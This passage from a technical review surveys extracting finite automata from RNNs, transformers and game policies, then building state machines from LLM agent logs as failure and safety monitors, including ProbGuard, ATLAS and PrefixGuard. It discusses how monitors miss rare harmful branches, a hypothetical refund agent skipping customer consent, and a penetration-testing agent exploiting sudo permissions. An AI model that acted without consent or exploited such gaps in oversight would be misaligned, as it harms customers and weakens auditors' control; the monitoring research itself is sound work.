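In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) extract an automaton without equivalence queries. They build a prefix tree from a few hundred sequences and label each node with the network's decision to accept or reject. They then merge two nodes if their labels match and their hidden states point in nearly the same direction, as measured by cosine similarity. Finally, they minimise the merged automaton to get the smallest one that accepts exactly the same sequences.

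With 300 sequences of length ten, this method recovered the correct automaton for Tomita languages 1 to 6 in all five trials. For language 7 it succeeded in three of the five trials, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. A method based on k-means clustering did equally well on the first six languages but scored only 57% on the seventh.

The extracted machine depends heavily on the similarity threshold. For language 2, a loose threshold merged so many nodes that the machine accepted only the empty sequence. A very strict threshold produced a correct machine with many redundant states, which minimisation then removed. Using a strict threshold and then minimising works well here because the labels are exact. With risks estimated from an agent's log, the same approach would leave an auditor with a large machine.

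The most surprising result came from training the networks after they had reached perfect accuracy. They reached 100% on held-out sequences after one or two passes through the training data, but Merrill and Tsilivis kept training them for about twenty more. For languages 1 to 6, the merged automaton tended to shrink during this extra training, even before minimisation, though its size sometimes rose suddenly. For language 6, the longer training also greatly reduced the number of sequences needed to extract the correct DFA.

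They speculate that longer training pushes the hidden units towards their extreme values of −1 and 1. Hidden states that play the same role would then collapse onto the same point, and a network whose units are all at the extremes is a finite automaton. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, had already observed that networks can become true finite automata if they train for long enough. Kolen's problem is therefore less worrying the longer a network trains. Two networks can also give identical answers on every test and still produce automata of different sizes, because a state count taken from hidden states depends partly on the length of training.

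### Transformers have no state to read off

Large language models are transformers, which give each symbol direct access to other parts of the sequence instead of updating a single hidden state from one symbol to the next. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) therefore train a recurrent network to imitate a transformer. They first train a small BERT-type transformer, which classifies text rather than generating it, on a formal language. The recurrent network then learns to copy the transformer's decisions and its final internal vector, and L* extracts a DFA from the recurrent network.

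BERT learned eight of the sixteen test languages perfectly, and the DFA agreed with it on every test sequence in those eight. On Tomita language 3, BERT was right 92% of the time and the DFA matched it 97% of the time. BERT's accuracy stayed close to 50% on five languages. For four of these, the DFA agreed with BERT on 69% to 76% of sequences.

On the fifth, parity, BERT's accuracy was 50%, so it had learned nothing useful about the task. The stand-in agreed with BERT only half the time, yet for unclear reasons the DFA extracted from that stand-in agreed with BERT on 99.6% of sequences.

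When BERT had learned a language imperfectly, the extracted automata could grow to around 30 states, although the correct ones have fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues interpret the extra states as a sign that the transformer had memorised sequences instead of learning the rule. That is plausible, but the automata were extracted from the stand-in, whose own errors could also add states, and the experiment cannot separate these from states that reflect what the transformer learned. The results also depend on the type of stand-in. For BERT on Tomita language 5, agreement was 75% to 76% with two types of recurrent network and 68% with a third.

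### Two tests that need no extraction

A researcher who already knows the true automaton can test whether a model behaves as if it tracked the same states, without extracting an automaton from the model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, derive two such tests from the Myhill–Nerode theorem. The compression test takes two prefixes that lead to the same true state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two prefixes that lead to different true states and checks whether the model correctly identifies continuations that are valid after one but not the other.

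These tests examine longer sequences because checking one step at a time can be very misleading. Consider a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players keep dropping discs until the board is full. Columns are rarely full, so a model that picks them at random, with no knowledge of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions and would look almost perfect on a test of single moves. But it would find none of the longer sequences that are legal on one board and illegal on another, so its recall on the distinction test would be zero.

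The main experiment uses taxi rides in Manhattan. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence gives a start, a destination and a list of turns. The state is the current intersection together with the destination, so the true DFA is finite but far from compact, with about 21 million states. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, and random walks.

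In the table below, compression is the average share of prefix pairs that the model correctly treats alike. Distinction recall is the share of true distinguishing continuations that the model gets right. The last column gives the share of routes that are valid when a random legal turn has a 10% chance of replacing each turn the model chose.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
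|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When there were no detours, all three models produced valid routes at least 96% of the time, and the first nearly always found the shortest. Simple probes of the models' internal activations could also identify the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. For comparison, they added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors alone don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

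The random-walk model distinguishes different states very well, but when two prefixes lead to the same state, it treats them alike only half the time. If a model allows different continuations after two prefixes, a faithful automaton must give those prefixes different states. A faithful automaton for this model would therefore split many of the true states. The refund agent could have the same problem. A rulebook has one state for "the customer has approved", but the agent might behave differently depending on whether the customer wrote "yes" or "go ahead, thanks". A machine with a single Approved state would then describe the rulebook better than it describes the agent.

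Vafa and colleagues also tested eight large language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 0.21, and the best score among the eight was 0.53. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models. The tests also require the true automaton, which exists for a seating puzzle but rarely for an agent's work. Cho and colleagues (2026) and Huang and colleagues (2026) both started from recorded agent traces rather than the hidden states of the underlying language models.

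### Turning a game-playing policy into a table

A network that recognises a language only accepts or rejects, while a policy has to choose actions. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract Moore machines, which are finite automata in which each state has an output attached. Here the output is the action that the policy takes. Their method has five steps:

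1. Train a recurrent policy as usual. For Atari games, one part of the network turns each screen image into a list of features, a GRU with 32 hidden units keeps the memory, and a final layer chooses the action.
2. Run the policy and record its features and memory. Then train two autoencoders, one for each. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer, the bottleneck, and reconstructs it on the other side. In this case every unit in the bottleneck has to take the value −1, 0 or 1.
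3. Insert both autoencoders into the policy, so that observations and memory have to pass through these discrete codes.
4. If the score drops, fine-tune the new network until its action probabilities match those of the original.
5. Run the network again and build a table with one row for each memory code that occurs and one column for each observation code. Fill in the transitions that occur, and then minimise the table.

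A memory bottleneck with 64 three-valued units allows 3^64 codes, about 3 × 10^30. The Pong policy used about 380 of them, and minimisation reduced these to three or four states. The ranges below cover four combinations of bottleneck sizes. The minimised machines retained the scores shown in the fourth column.

| Game | Original score | Score after insertion | Score after fine-tuning | States before minimising | States after |
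|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

In four games the machine played as well as the network or almost as well. In Breakout it lost about half the score, which Koul and colleagues traced to a rare moment after the first board is cleared, when the player has to press the fire button to continue. The autoencoders reconstructed this moment badly, so the machine never pressed the button and the game timed out. This matters for auditors because harmful moments in an agent's work may also be rare, and a method that learns mainly from common situations can lose them.

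Koul and colleagues also tested the method on tasks where they already knew the smallest correct machine. In eleven of twelve settings of a synthetic task, the method found that machine, and in the twelfth it found one with 50 states instead of ten. On Tomita language 5, a bottleneck with eight units led to 115 states after minimisation, while one with sixteen units led to the correct four. The eight-unit bottleneck led to more states because its codes reproduced the network less accurately. A researcher who didn't know the correct number might have concluded that the policy was complicated.

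The small machines showed how the policies used memory. In a three-state machine for Pong, the next state depended only on the observation, not on the current state, so the policy seemed to need no memory. The machines for Bowling and Freeway had only one observation symbol, which means that those policies ignored the screen and followed a fixed sequence of actions. The Freeway policy went up at every step. Koul and colleagues did not try to interpret the individual states and observations in the more complicated games.

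### Small machines that are hard to read

Two of the same researchers later worked with others to understand such machines in detail and found it very difficult (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021). *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* shows four Pong frames that all lead into one state of the minimised machine, although to a human they look like quite different moments in the game. Minimisation merges any states it can without changing which action follows which history, regardless of what those states mean to a person.

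The table from the fifth step makes such merging easier. One of the Pong machines in the 2021 paper had 383 states and 369 observation symbols before minimisation, which gave its table about 141,000 cells. The game was deterministic and the policy repeated itself, so probably only a few hundred cells had an entry. The minimisation algorithm is designed for incomplete tables and can fill the blanks in any way that allows more merging. Few entries can conflict, so it is unsurprising that hundreds of states collapse into three, the number of actions in the game. An auditor's log also leaves most combinations of state and event blank, which gives a merging algorithm similar freedom.

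Danesh and colleagues instead start from the full machine and simplify only the drawing. They replace each unbranched chain of states with a single arrow, labelled with the chain's length. They unroll loops that the policy goes through only once per visit, and merge parallel arrows between two states. They can also collapse the start and end of a game, when actions have no effect. The remaining states are decision points, where the next state depends on what the policy observes. A Bowling machine with 630 states had only five decision points.

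For each decision point, the researchers then looked for the parts of the screen that determined which branch the policy took. One Pong policy had a single decision point, which it reached once per round, and the frames that led to different branches were almost identical. The ball's starting position differs very slightly between odd and even rounds, and the policy had learned to take a different branch in each case, although this did not affect its play.

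To check whether such choices matter, Danesh and colleagues remove branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and send the policy down the most common branch instead. They leave a branch out if the score doesn't fall by more than a set amount. In all seven Atari games they tested, this removed every decision point, including as many as 102 in Space Invaders, without lowering the score. Each policy became a fixed script that needed no information from the screen.

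For Pong, this nearly reverses the 2018 explanation. The minimised machine suggested a player that reacts to the screen and needs no memory, whereas the pruned machine follows a memorised script without using the screen. Both scored the maximum of 21. Either source of information is enough in a deterministic game, because the current frame shows how much time has passed and the time determines the frame. So even a machine that reproduces the behaviour perfectly may not show what the policy relies on.

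Pruning can also hide risks from an auditor, because it removes branches based only on their effect on the score. Suppose the refund agent sometimes asks for consent and sometimes doesn't. τ-bench doesn't reward asking, so pruning by task success could remove the branch where the agent asks. The state machine would then no longer show the difference between asking and not asking, which matters for harm. An auditor would have to prune by a measure of harm instead.

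Danesh and colleagues got clearer results on two simple control tasks in which each run starts differently. In CartPole, where the policy has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, the pruned machine had four states and two decision points and kept the full score of 500. It moved left or right depending mainly on how fast the pole was falling and in which direction. Lunar Lander, where the policy has to land a spacecraft, was much harder to simplify. Pruning left 184 decision points in the machine for one policy and 230 in the machine for another. Minimisation produced compact machines for the same two policies, with 41 and 19 states, but lowered their scores from 180 to 165 and from 205 to 147. One likely reason is that new runs reached cells that had been blank in the table, where the minimised machine's action was partly an accident of merging.

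None of these machines has a risk attached to its states. In the deterministic Atari games, a policy that always picks the same action in the same situation plays the same game every time. Every state on its path leads to the same result, so the states cannot differ in risk. When Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with randomness, the paths from different runs shared few states. They suggest that either their method was inadequate or the policies store many separate scripts and follow whichever fits best. A customer-service agent's situation is closer to the games with randomness, because the agent samples its actions and meets a different customer each time.

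## State machines built from the recorded runs of LLM agents

Researchers could query the small networks in the previous section as often as they liked, and could usually read their hidden states. But an auditor of a language-model agent often has only the log. Cho and colleagues work under this restriction, and build their state machines from twelve public collections of traces, which cover coding, web browsing, customer service and other work.

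### From a log to a machine

The first step is to reduce each message to a symbol. A tool call becomes the name of the tool, and an ordinary message becomes a label giving its sender and content type. For coding agents that type commands, the symbol is a category such as "search" or "edit", assigned from the first word of the command.

Suppose a coding agent's run comes out as *user, search, edit, search, execute*. The construction then has three steps:

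1. Put the run into a prefix tree. One run gives an unbranched chain, with a root and five further nodes. A second run, *user, search, execute*, would share the first three nodes and then branch off.
2. Merge all nodes that the same event leads into. Two nodes in the chain follow a *search*, so they become one state.
3. Drop any arrow that occurs exactly once in the whole log, unless it is the only way out of its state.

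After the second step, the chain has become a machine with five states:

| State | Where its arrows lead |
|---|---|
| Start | User |
| User | Search |
| Search | Edit, Execute |
| Edit | Search |
| Execute | (end of the run) |

The two visits to Search create a loop, so the machine also accepts runs that are not in the recordings, such as one that alternates between searching and editing fifty times before executing anything.

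The third step makes sense only for a larger log. If one run in a thousand goes straight from the user's request to executing code, the method treats this as a one-off digression and deletes the arrow. This keeps the diagram simple, but an auditor might want to see that run more than any other.

The second step determines the number of states. Every state except Start contains all the nodes that one particular event leads into, so there is exactly one state per event, plus Start. Deleting arrows doesn't change the count. Cho and colleagues prove this as a theorem, which explains why their machines, built from twelve alphabets of 6 to 42 symbols, have 7 to 43 states.

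The machines are small because of the symbols the researchers chose, so their size is not a discovery about agents. In SWE-agent, a collection of 2,000 runs by coding agents, the raw logs contain 175 different commands. Sorting these into seven categories led to an alphabet of 24 symbols and a machine of 25 states. With a separate symbol for each command, the same runs would have produced at least 176 states. The small machines do show that agents with a limited set of tools can be described with a limited set of symbols, but this may not be true of agents that write their own tools or act through free text.

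The number of states is also not the smallest possible. Cho and colleagues say in the current paper that the machine is not the minimal DFA of the recorded prefixes, although they call it "provably minimal" in the abstract published by the ICML machine-learning conference. For example, if every tool call can lead only to a tool result, the states for the different tools all allow the same continuations, so minimisation would merge them.

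### A memory of one event

Each state stands for the last event, so the machine can predict the next event only from the last one, as a bigram model does. Cho and colleagues found that their machine's predictions agree with those of a bigram model to within 0.0009 bits on all twelve datasets. Bits here measure the average uncertainty about the next event, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

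A bigram model, a state machine that predicts each event from only the one before it, does surprisingly well on these logs. Across five datasets, it needs 0.93 bits per event, compared with 2.44 for a model that uses only how common each event is. Methods that also use earlier events need about 0.73, so those events contain some information that the machine's state doesn't capture.

The machine's state is just the last event, so it adds no new information to a predictor that already uses several previous events. Cho and colleagues still found that adding the state to such a predictor reduced the average error by 0.155 bits. They attribute the gain to having more observations per state, which makes the estimated probabilities more reliable. When they used logistic regression instead, the gain was only 0.019 bits.

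The last-event method can't check the refund agent's consent rule, because it remembers only one event. It would build four states, Start, Read, Yes and Refund, although three are enough for the check. It would still merge the prefixes *read* and *yes, read*, since both end in Read. An auditor needs to separate them because a refund breaks the rule after the first but not after the second. The state risk of Read would be an average of the two cases.

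In Cho and colleagues' state machine, two traces with the same events in a different order end up in different states only if their last events differ. For example, *user, search, edit, search, execute* and *user, edit, search, search, execute* both end in Execute. Cho and colleagues are therefore only partly right to describe their states as sensitive to order.

### What predicts failure

Replay fitness predicts whether a run will fail no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. The machines have an arrow for nearly every event in new traces. Average fitness is at least 0.997 in every dataset, and failed and successful runs both score close to 1.

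To predict failure, Cho and colleagues calculate features for each trace and give them to a classifier built from 200 small decision trees. For each state, the features include how often and when the run visits it, how long the messages there are and how many errors occur there. Five more features measure how surprising the run's path is compared with the machine's usual transitions. The table gives the results on held-out traces.

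| Dataset | Type of work | Symbols | States | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | Customer service | 42 | 43 | 0.941 |
| WebArena | Web browsing | 24 | 25 | 0.903 |
| ATBench | Mixed, labelled for safety | 14 | 15 | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | Desktop programs | 24 | 25 | 0.890 |
| τ²-bench airline | Customer service | 17 | 18 | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 24 | 25 | 0.799 |
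| τ²-bench retail | Customer service | 18 | 19 | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 26 | 27 | 0.774 |
| SWE-smith | Coding, synthetic tasks | 9 | 10 | 0.703 |

These are good scores, and the one on ATBench, where half of the 1,000 traces are unsafe, is the most relevant to harm. But they measure the performance of the classifier, which uses much more information than the state. The classifier can rate two runs very differently even when they take exactly the same path through the machine, because one has longer messages or more errors.

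In a simpler model for SWE-agent, the feature with the largest weight was whether the run ended by submitting its work, which the state machine records. The next largest was the average length of messages in the editing state. Longer messages predicted failure, as did frequent errors while editing. An auditor can understand all three features, but she would have to read the messages to find the last two because the diagram doesn't show them.

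Comparing these features with ones that need no machine is a better test of the machine itself. On held-out SWE-agent traces, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.813 with the per-state features and 0.793 with counts of events, counts of pairs of events, and statistics such as the length of the run. On SWE-smith, the figures were 0.718 and 0.703. The comparison is slightly unfair to the second set of features, which contains no message content. Both sets include how often a run visits each state, because that number equals the count of the corresponding event. The small gap may come entirely from message lengths and error rates.

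A few of the results are closer to state risk in the sense used here. About 84% of SWE-agent runs fail. After the agent receives a message, runs succeed 25.3% of the time if it submits its work next and 9.6% of the time if it goes back to editing. An auditor could use this difference to decide which runs to read first, but it wouldn't reassure her about either path, since both usually end in failure. The contrast is sharper in SWE-smith, where 90% of runs fail when the agent responds to a tool result with plain text instead of another tool call, compared with 25% of runs overall. A state machine should provide this kind of warning, if the pattern holds on runs that weren't used to find it.

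Other contrasts are less convincing. Cho and colleagues also built separate machines from the successful and the failed SWE-agent runs. The failed runs used all 25 states and the successful ones only 9, but the 16 states that only failed runs visited are rare variants created when the software parsed tool output. Failed runs outnumber successful ones by about five to one, so most rare variants would appear only in failed runs even if they had nothing to do with failure. On τ²-bench, the machines for success and failure had the same states and arrows, and only the frequencies differed.

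### An alarm that stops most good runs

Cho and colleagues also turn the machine into a monitor with two rules, which set thresholds for how much a run goes round in cycles and how many different states it has visited. On SWE-agent, 85.9% of the monitor's alerts were for runs that failed (its precision), and it caught 95.5% of the failures (its recall). On average, it raised the alert 32% of the way through the run.

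This monitor's F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, is 0.904. Because 84.3% of runs fail, a monitor that flags every run would have a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.914. The two rules therefore score slightly worse than flagging every run, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge.

The monitor's false-alarm rate is about 84%. Out of 1,000 runs, 843 fail, and the monitor flags about 805 of them. Its precision is 85.9%, so it must flag about 937 runs in total, including 132 of the 157 successful ones. An organisation that stopped every flagged run would save a lot of computing time but lose most of its successful work.

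Features from the first quarter of each SWE-agent run gave an AUROC of 0.66, which is better than chance but modest. A high failure rate doesn't inflate this measure. With a much stricter threshold for cycles, every alert was correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of failures. That could suit an auditor who wants to stop hopeless runs automatically and leave the others alone.

The rules don't transfer well. On τ²-bench airline, the monitor's precision was 1.27 times the share of runs that fail. On τ²-bench retail it was 0.95 times, so picking runs at random would have been slightly more precise. Loops also mean different things in different types of work. Failed SWE-agent runs return to earlier states about twice as often as successful ones (55 times compared with 25), but on WebArena the successful runs return more often, probably because browsing requires some exploration.

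### Grouping events by outcome

Because the last-event merge ignores outcomes, Cho and colleagues also try a method that uses the outcome labels to sort events into a few groups, each of which becomes a larger state. It looks for groups that minimise

I(C; A) − β × I(C; Y)

where A is the event, C is its group and Y is the outcome of the run. I(C; A) measures how much the group reveals about which event occurred, and I(C; Y) measures how much it reveals about the outcome. The first term favours coarse groups, while the second favours groups that separate success from failure, and β sets the balance between them. If "search" and "open file" occur in runs that fail equally often, the method can merge them at little cost. If refunds occur in riskier runs than exchanges do, it has a reason to keep them apart. A second round then sorts the groups into two or three broader phases.

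Across eight datasets, the average AUROC rose from 0.679 with plain event counts to 0.722 with the groups and phases. The largest gain was on ATBench, from 0.553 to 0.696, with six groups and three phases. There was almost no gain on SWE-agent and OSWorld. The results use the best number of groups and value of β for each dataset, so some of the smaller gains may be due to that choice.

A related variant keeps one state per event but adds each state's success rate and a measure of how differently successful and failed runs continue from it. A model that uses only the length and variety of the run had an AUROC of 0.555 on ATBench and 0.625 on τ²-bench airline. The variant raised these to 0.703 and 0.777. It made no difference on SWE-agent, because successful and failed runs continue from each state in almost the same way.

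On ATBench, a small machine with a few outcome-based states separates safe runs from unsafe ones to some extent. Counting events is hardly better than chance, but taking outcomes into account raises the AUROC to about 0.70, with as few as six groups. The further rise to the headline 0.894 depends on a stronger classifier and a fuller list of features, which includes message content and surprise.

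### One machine for four language models

The τ²-bench traces come from four language models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A single state machine built from all their runs replays each model's runs perfectly. Cho and colleagues conclude that the structure of an agent's behaviour appears to depend more on the harness than on the language model.

Perfect replay is weaker evidence than it seems, because the machine was built from runs of the same four models and merging never removes a path that occurs in the log. Testing a machine built from one model's runs on another model's runs is more informative. The table gives the average results of that test and shows how well a failure classifier trained on one model works on the same model and on the others.

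| τ²-bench suite | Replay fitness on other models | Failure AUROC, same model | Failure AUROC, other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.962 | 0.926 | 0.773 |
| Retail | 0.972 | 0.749 | 0.681 |
| Telecom | 0.990 | 0.956 | 0.905 |

The arrows transfer almost completely from one model to another, because many of them describe the software's turn order, which any model in the same harness would produce. In the retail log, the tool's result always comes immediately after an order lookup, whichever model requested it, because the harness runs the tool and returns the answer. Similarly, when the agent writes to the customer, the customer replies next.

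The signs of failure transfer less well between models. The gap between the last two columns averages 0.09, and for one pair of models on the airline tasks the AUROC fell to 0.56. The models seem to use the same paths at different frequencies and to fail in partly different ways. An auditor who replaced one model with another in the same harness might get nearly the same diagram but would have to estimate the risks again.

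The experiment also tests only half of the claim, because it changes the model and keeps the harness fixed. To show that the harness matters more, someone would have to run one model in several harnesses that offer the same tools and check whether the state machine changes. Comparing the three suites doesn't settle this, because their tools differ, and that automatically changes the number of states.

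### States chosen for a particular danger

A person can define the danger first and build the states around it, instead of looking for risky states in a log. *Pro²Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) presents a monitor of this kind, now called ProbGuard. In one example, a household robot must never run a microwave with a fork inside. The states record whether the fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. These two conditions give four states, and a fifth marks the end of the task.

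ProbGuard uses recorded runs to estimate how likely the agent is to move from each state to each of the others. The result is a Markov chain, a state machine in which every arrow has a probability and the next state depends only on the current one. For the household robot, ProbGuard adds one to the number of times a move occurred, then divides by the number of visits to the starting state plus the number of moves possible from it. If the agent has left a state eight times, always by the same move, and one other move is possible, the unseen move gets a probability of 1/10 instead of 0. Cho and colleagues' method, by contrast, deletes a move that occurred only once.

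The chain then gives the chance of ever reaching the unsafe state. Suppose that the fork is in the microwave and the microwave is off. At each step, the agent has a 50% chance of staying in this state, a 15% chance of switching the microwave on and a 35% chance of finishing the task. If x is the chance of eventually reaching the unsafe state, then

x = 0.15 + 0.5x

because the agent either gets there immediately or stays where it is and faces the same chance again. The solution is x = 0.30, twice the risk of the next step alone. With more states there is one such equation for each, and software solves them together. In Wang and Sun's version, learned from recorded runs, the risk was 0.04 at the start and 0.34 once the fork was inside. The monitor can therefore intervene before anything dangerous has happened.

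These states have much of what an auditor would want. They are few, each has a plain description, and the risk attached to them is of harm. But the method only estimates how likely a known danger is. Somebody has to know beforehand that a fork in a microwave is dangerous, because the method can't identify a danger that nobody has listed.

Wang and Sun tested ProbGuard on a GPT-4o-mini agent in simulated homes, with 30 recorded runs for each task. When the predicted chance of staying safe fell below a threshold, the monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

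| Response | Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented almost all the harm but also stopped the agent from completing most of its tasks. Warning the agent was a better compromise, since it removed about two thirds of the unsafe runs and kept four fifths of the completed tasks. But the monitor learned its probabilities from agents that received no warnings and doesn't update them during use, so they may be wrong for an agent that has just been warned.

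Wang and Sun also tested the monitor on a simulated self-driving system, which is not based on a language model. The monitor warned before the violation in all seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. The longest warning came at a threshold of 0.7, where the false-alarm rate on safe drives was 100%. At 0.3 there were no false alarms, but the warning came less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios.

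Both tests used far less data than a formal guarantee would need. For the household chains, Wang and Sun calculate that they would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to be 95% confident that the estimated risk is within 0.1 of the true risk. Even then, the guarantee would assume that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. If the conditions leave something out, more data won't correct the error.

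Cho and colleagues compared ProbGuard with their own classifier on five datasets for which nobody had written such conditions. They used the last event as ProbGuard's state and treated the events most associated with failure as the unsafe ones. They also tried 20 settings per dataset and kept the best. ProbGuard's average AUROC was 0.641, and their classifier's was 0.817.

They take this as evidence for their machine, but both methods used practically the same states, one for each event. The difference was that ProbGuard reduced each trace to a single probability of reaching a bad state, whereas the classifier also used message lengths, error rates and surprise. The comparison is therefore more useful for estimating how much risk the last-event states reveal by themselves, which is some, but not very much.

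### Symbols proposed by a language model

In both methods, a person wrote the rules that produced the symbols or conditions. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a language model. It studies a penetration-testing agent, which tries to break into computers so that their owners can find the weaknesses. The agent made 20 attempts on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines.

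The language model first reads the runs and proposes categories for the agent's commands and for the computer's responses. It then merges categories that mean nearly the same thing and labels each step with one command category and one response category. For example, the command `sudo -l` lists what a user may do with administrator rights. If the list includes a permission the agent could exploit, the model labels the response "exploitable sudo". An auditor can read these labels without consulting the recorded run, but she has to trust that the model applied them correctly.

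A state-merging algorithm called Alergia then turns the labelled runs into a Markov chain. It merges two nodes of the prefix tree only if what follows them is statistically similar, so the same label can appear in several states when the agent's later behaviour differs. Such a method could in principle distinguish a read after an approval from a read without one. But the number of labels no longer limits the number of states, and two of the chains had 41 and 57 states.

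Finer states don't always predict better. When Cho and colleagues applied Alergia to the τ²-bench telecom runs, it produced a machine with 75 states, compared with 43 in their own. With the same kinds of features and the same classifier, the Alergia machine had a cross-validated AUROC of 0.748, while theirs had 0.923. They argue that the additional states each had too few observations.

The chains in *ATLAS* nevertheless show habits that are hard to see in single runs. On one computer, the agent usually began by looking up user information or checking its administrator rights. After looking up user information, it often produced a malformed command. Once it had found the exploitable setting, it took control immediately in only 30% of cases. In the rest it kept exploring, although it already had what it needed. The 30% is a rough estimate, because even if all 20 runs passed through that state,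 the true figure could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

The chain shows inefficiency here but no difference in risk between states, because every recorded path on that computer eventually succeeded. The risk is 0 in every state if failure is the bad outcome, and 1 in every state if success is, as it would be for the owner of a real computer.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also shortened the larger chains for explanation. For one computer, they kept only the shortest paths to success and removed the loops, which reduced 57 states to 7 and showed that the crucial step was reading the history of earlier commands. For another, they dropped unlikely arrows and merged states that lead back to each other, which reduced 41 states to 7. However, one of the merged states hid the important step of reading a file that the agent needed to succeed. Both diagrams leave out every state from which the agent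 could no longer succeed, so an auditor who wanted to know where runs go wrong would have to shorten the chain in a way that keeps the paths to failure.

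## Automata extracted alongside a learned failure monitor

Cho and colleagues wrote rules to turn steps into symbols, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used a language model. Both groups fixed the symbols before looking at which runs had failed. PrefixGuard instead trains a neural network to learn the symbols and predict failure at the same time. An algorithm then builds a DFA from those symbols by merging prefixes of similar risk. Because both stages take risk into account, this method is more likely than the others to produce a small machine whose states differ in risk.

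### From raw steps to learned events

One agent's log may contain browser commands with long page descriptions, and another's may contain tool calls inside chat messages, so PrefixGuard first converts every step into a record with fixed fields: background data, the action with its tool and arguments, the result with its status, and what the agent observed. A language model writes the conversion program once for each benchmark, using a sample of training traces. The program then runs without a language model, so scoring a new step takes little compute.

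The next stage turns each record into a list of numbers, one for each word or pair of neighbouring words. A word gets a high number if it appears often in this record but rarely in others. A small network uses this list to assign the step a probability for each of 16 or 32 possible events. At each step, the GRU takes these probabilities as input and outputs a risk score between 0 and 1.

Huang and colleagues train the two networks together, using labels based only on how each run ended. Two steps therefore tend to become the same event if treating them alike barely worsens the prediction, even if a person would not group them. In one machine for τ²-bench, the same event covers rebooting a customer's phone and checking whether it can send picture messages. An extra term in the training objective rewards the network for choosing one event confidently at each step and for using the whole alphabet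 across the log.

A DFA reads exactly one symbol per step, so it receives only the most probable event, called the hard event. If the network assigns a step 55% probability to event 3 and 45% to event 9, the DFA receives event 3 without the probabilities.

### Labels that depend on a horizon

Each run has one outcome label, but the monitor requires a label for each prefix. Huang and colleagues call a prefix risky if the run fails and at most H steps remain, where H is the horizon. In a failed run of 20 steps with H = 3, the last four prefixes are risky. With an unlimited horizon, all 20 are.

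Suppose the refund agent sends money to the wrong card at step 5 and the run fails at step 20. With H = 3, the prefix that ends in the mistake counts as safe. With an unlimited horizon it counts as risky, but so does the greeting at step 1, so neither label picks out the mistake. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), which names PrefixGuard as one of the closest works to its own, instead uses the first critical error that the agent never corrects to separate sound early prefixes from those already heading for failure. An auditor would find these labels more useful, but someone or something has to locate the error in every failed training run, whereas the benchmark provides the outcome without extra labelling.

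All these labels concern task failure, unlike the unsafe states in *ProbGuard*, which concern harm.

### The merge test

The algorithm puts the hard events of all training runs into a prefix tree and counts, at each node, how many prefixes end there and how many of those are risky. It keeps a set of finished states, starting with only the root. At each step, it takes the most visited node that directly follows a finished state and merges it into the compatible finished state whose risk is closest to its own. If no finished state is compatible, the node becomes a new finished state.

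In full, the test of compatibility described earlier requires that two nodes with n and m prefixes and observed risks r₁ and r₂ satisfy

|r₁ − r₂| ≤ √(½ ln(2/η)) × (1/√n + 1/√m)

both at the nodes themselves and after every event they share. The factor of 1.36 given earlier comes from Huang and colleagues' choice of η = 0.05, and a higher η makes the test stricter. Take two nodes with observed risks of 0.10 and 0.35, a difference of 0.25:

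| η | Prefixes at each node | Allowed difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.27 | Merge |
| 0.05 | 400 | 0.14 | Stay apart |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.17 | Stay apart |

A value of 0.05 makes the test lenient about merging, though it may look like a strict significance level. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012) uses the same inequality to compare frequencies rather than risks. There the parameter limits the chance of keeping two nodes apart when they are the same, and a smaller value produces a smaller model. *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* (2026) states that the parameter bounds the chance of wrongly refusing a merge at any sample size, while the chance of wrongly merging depends on the amount of data.

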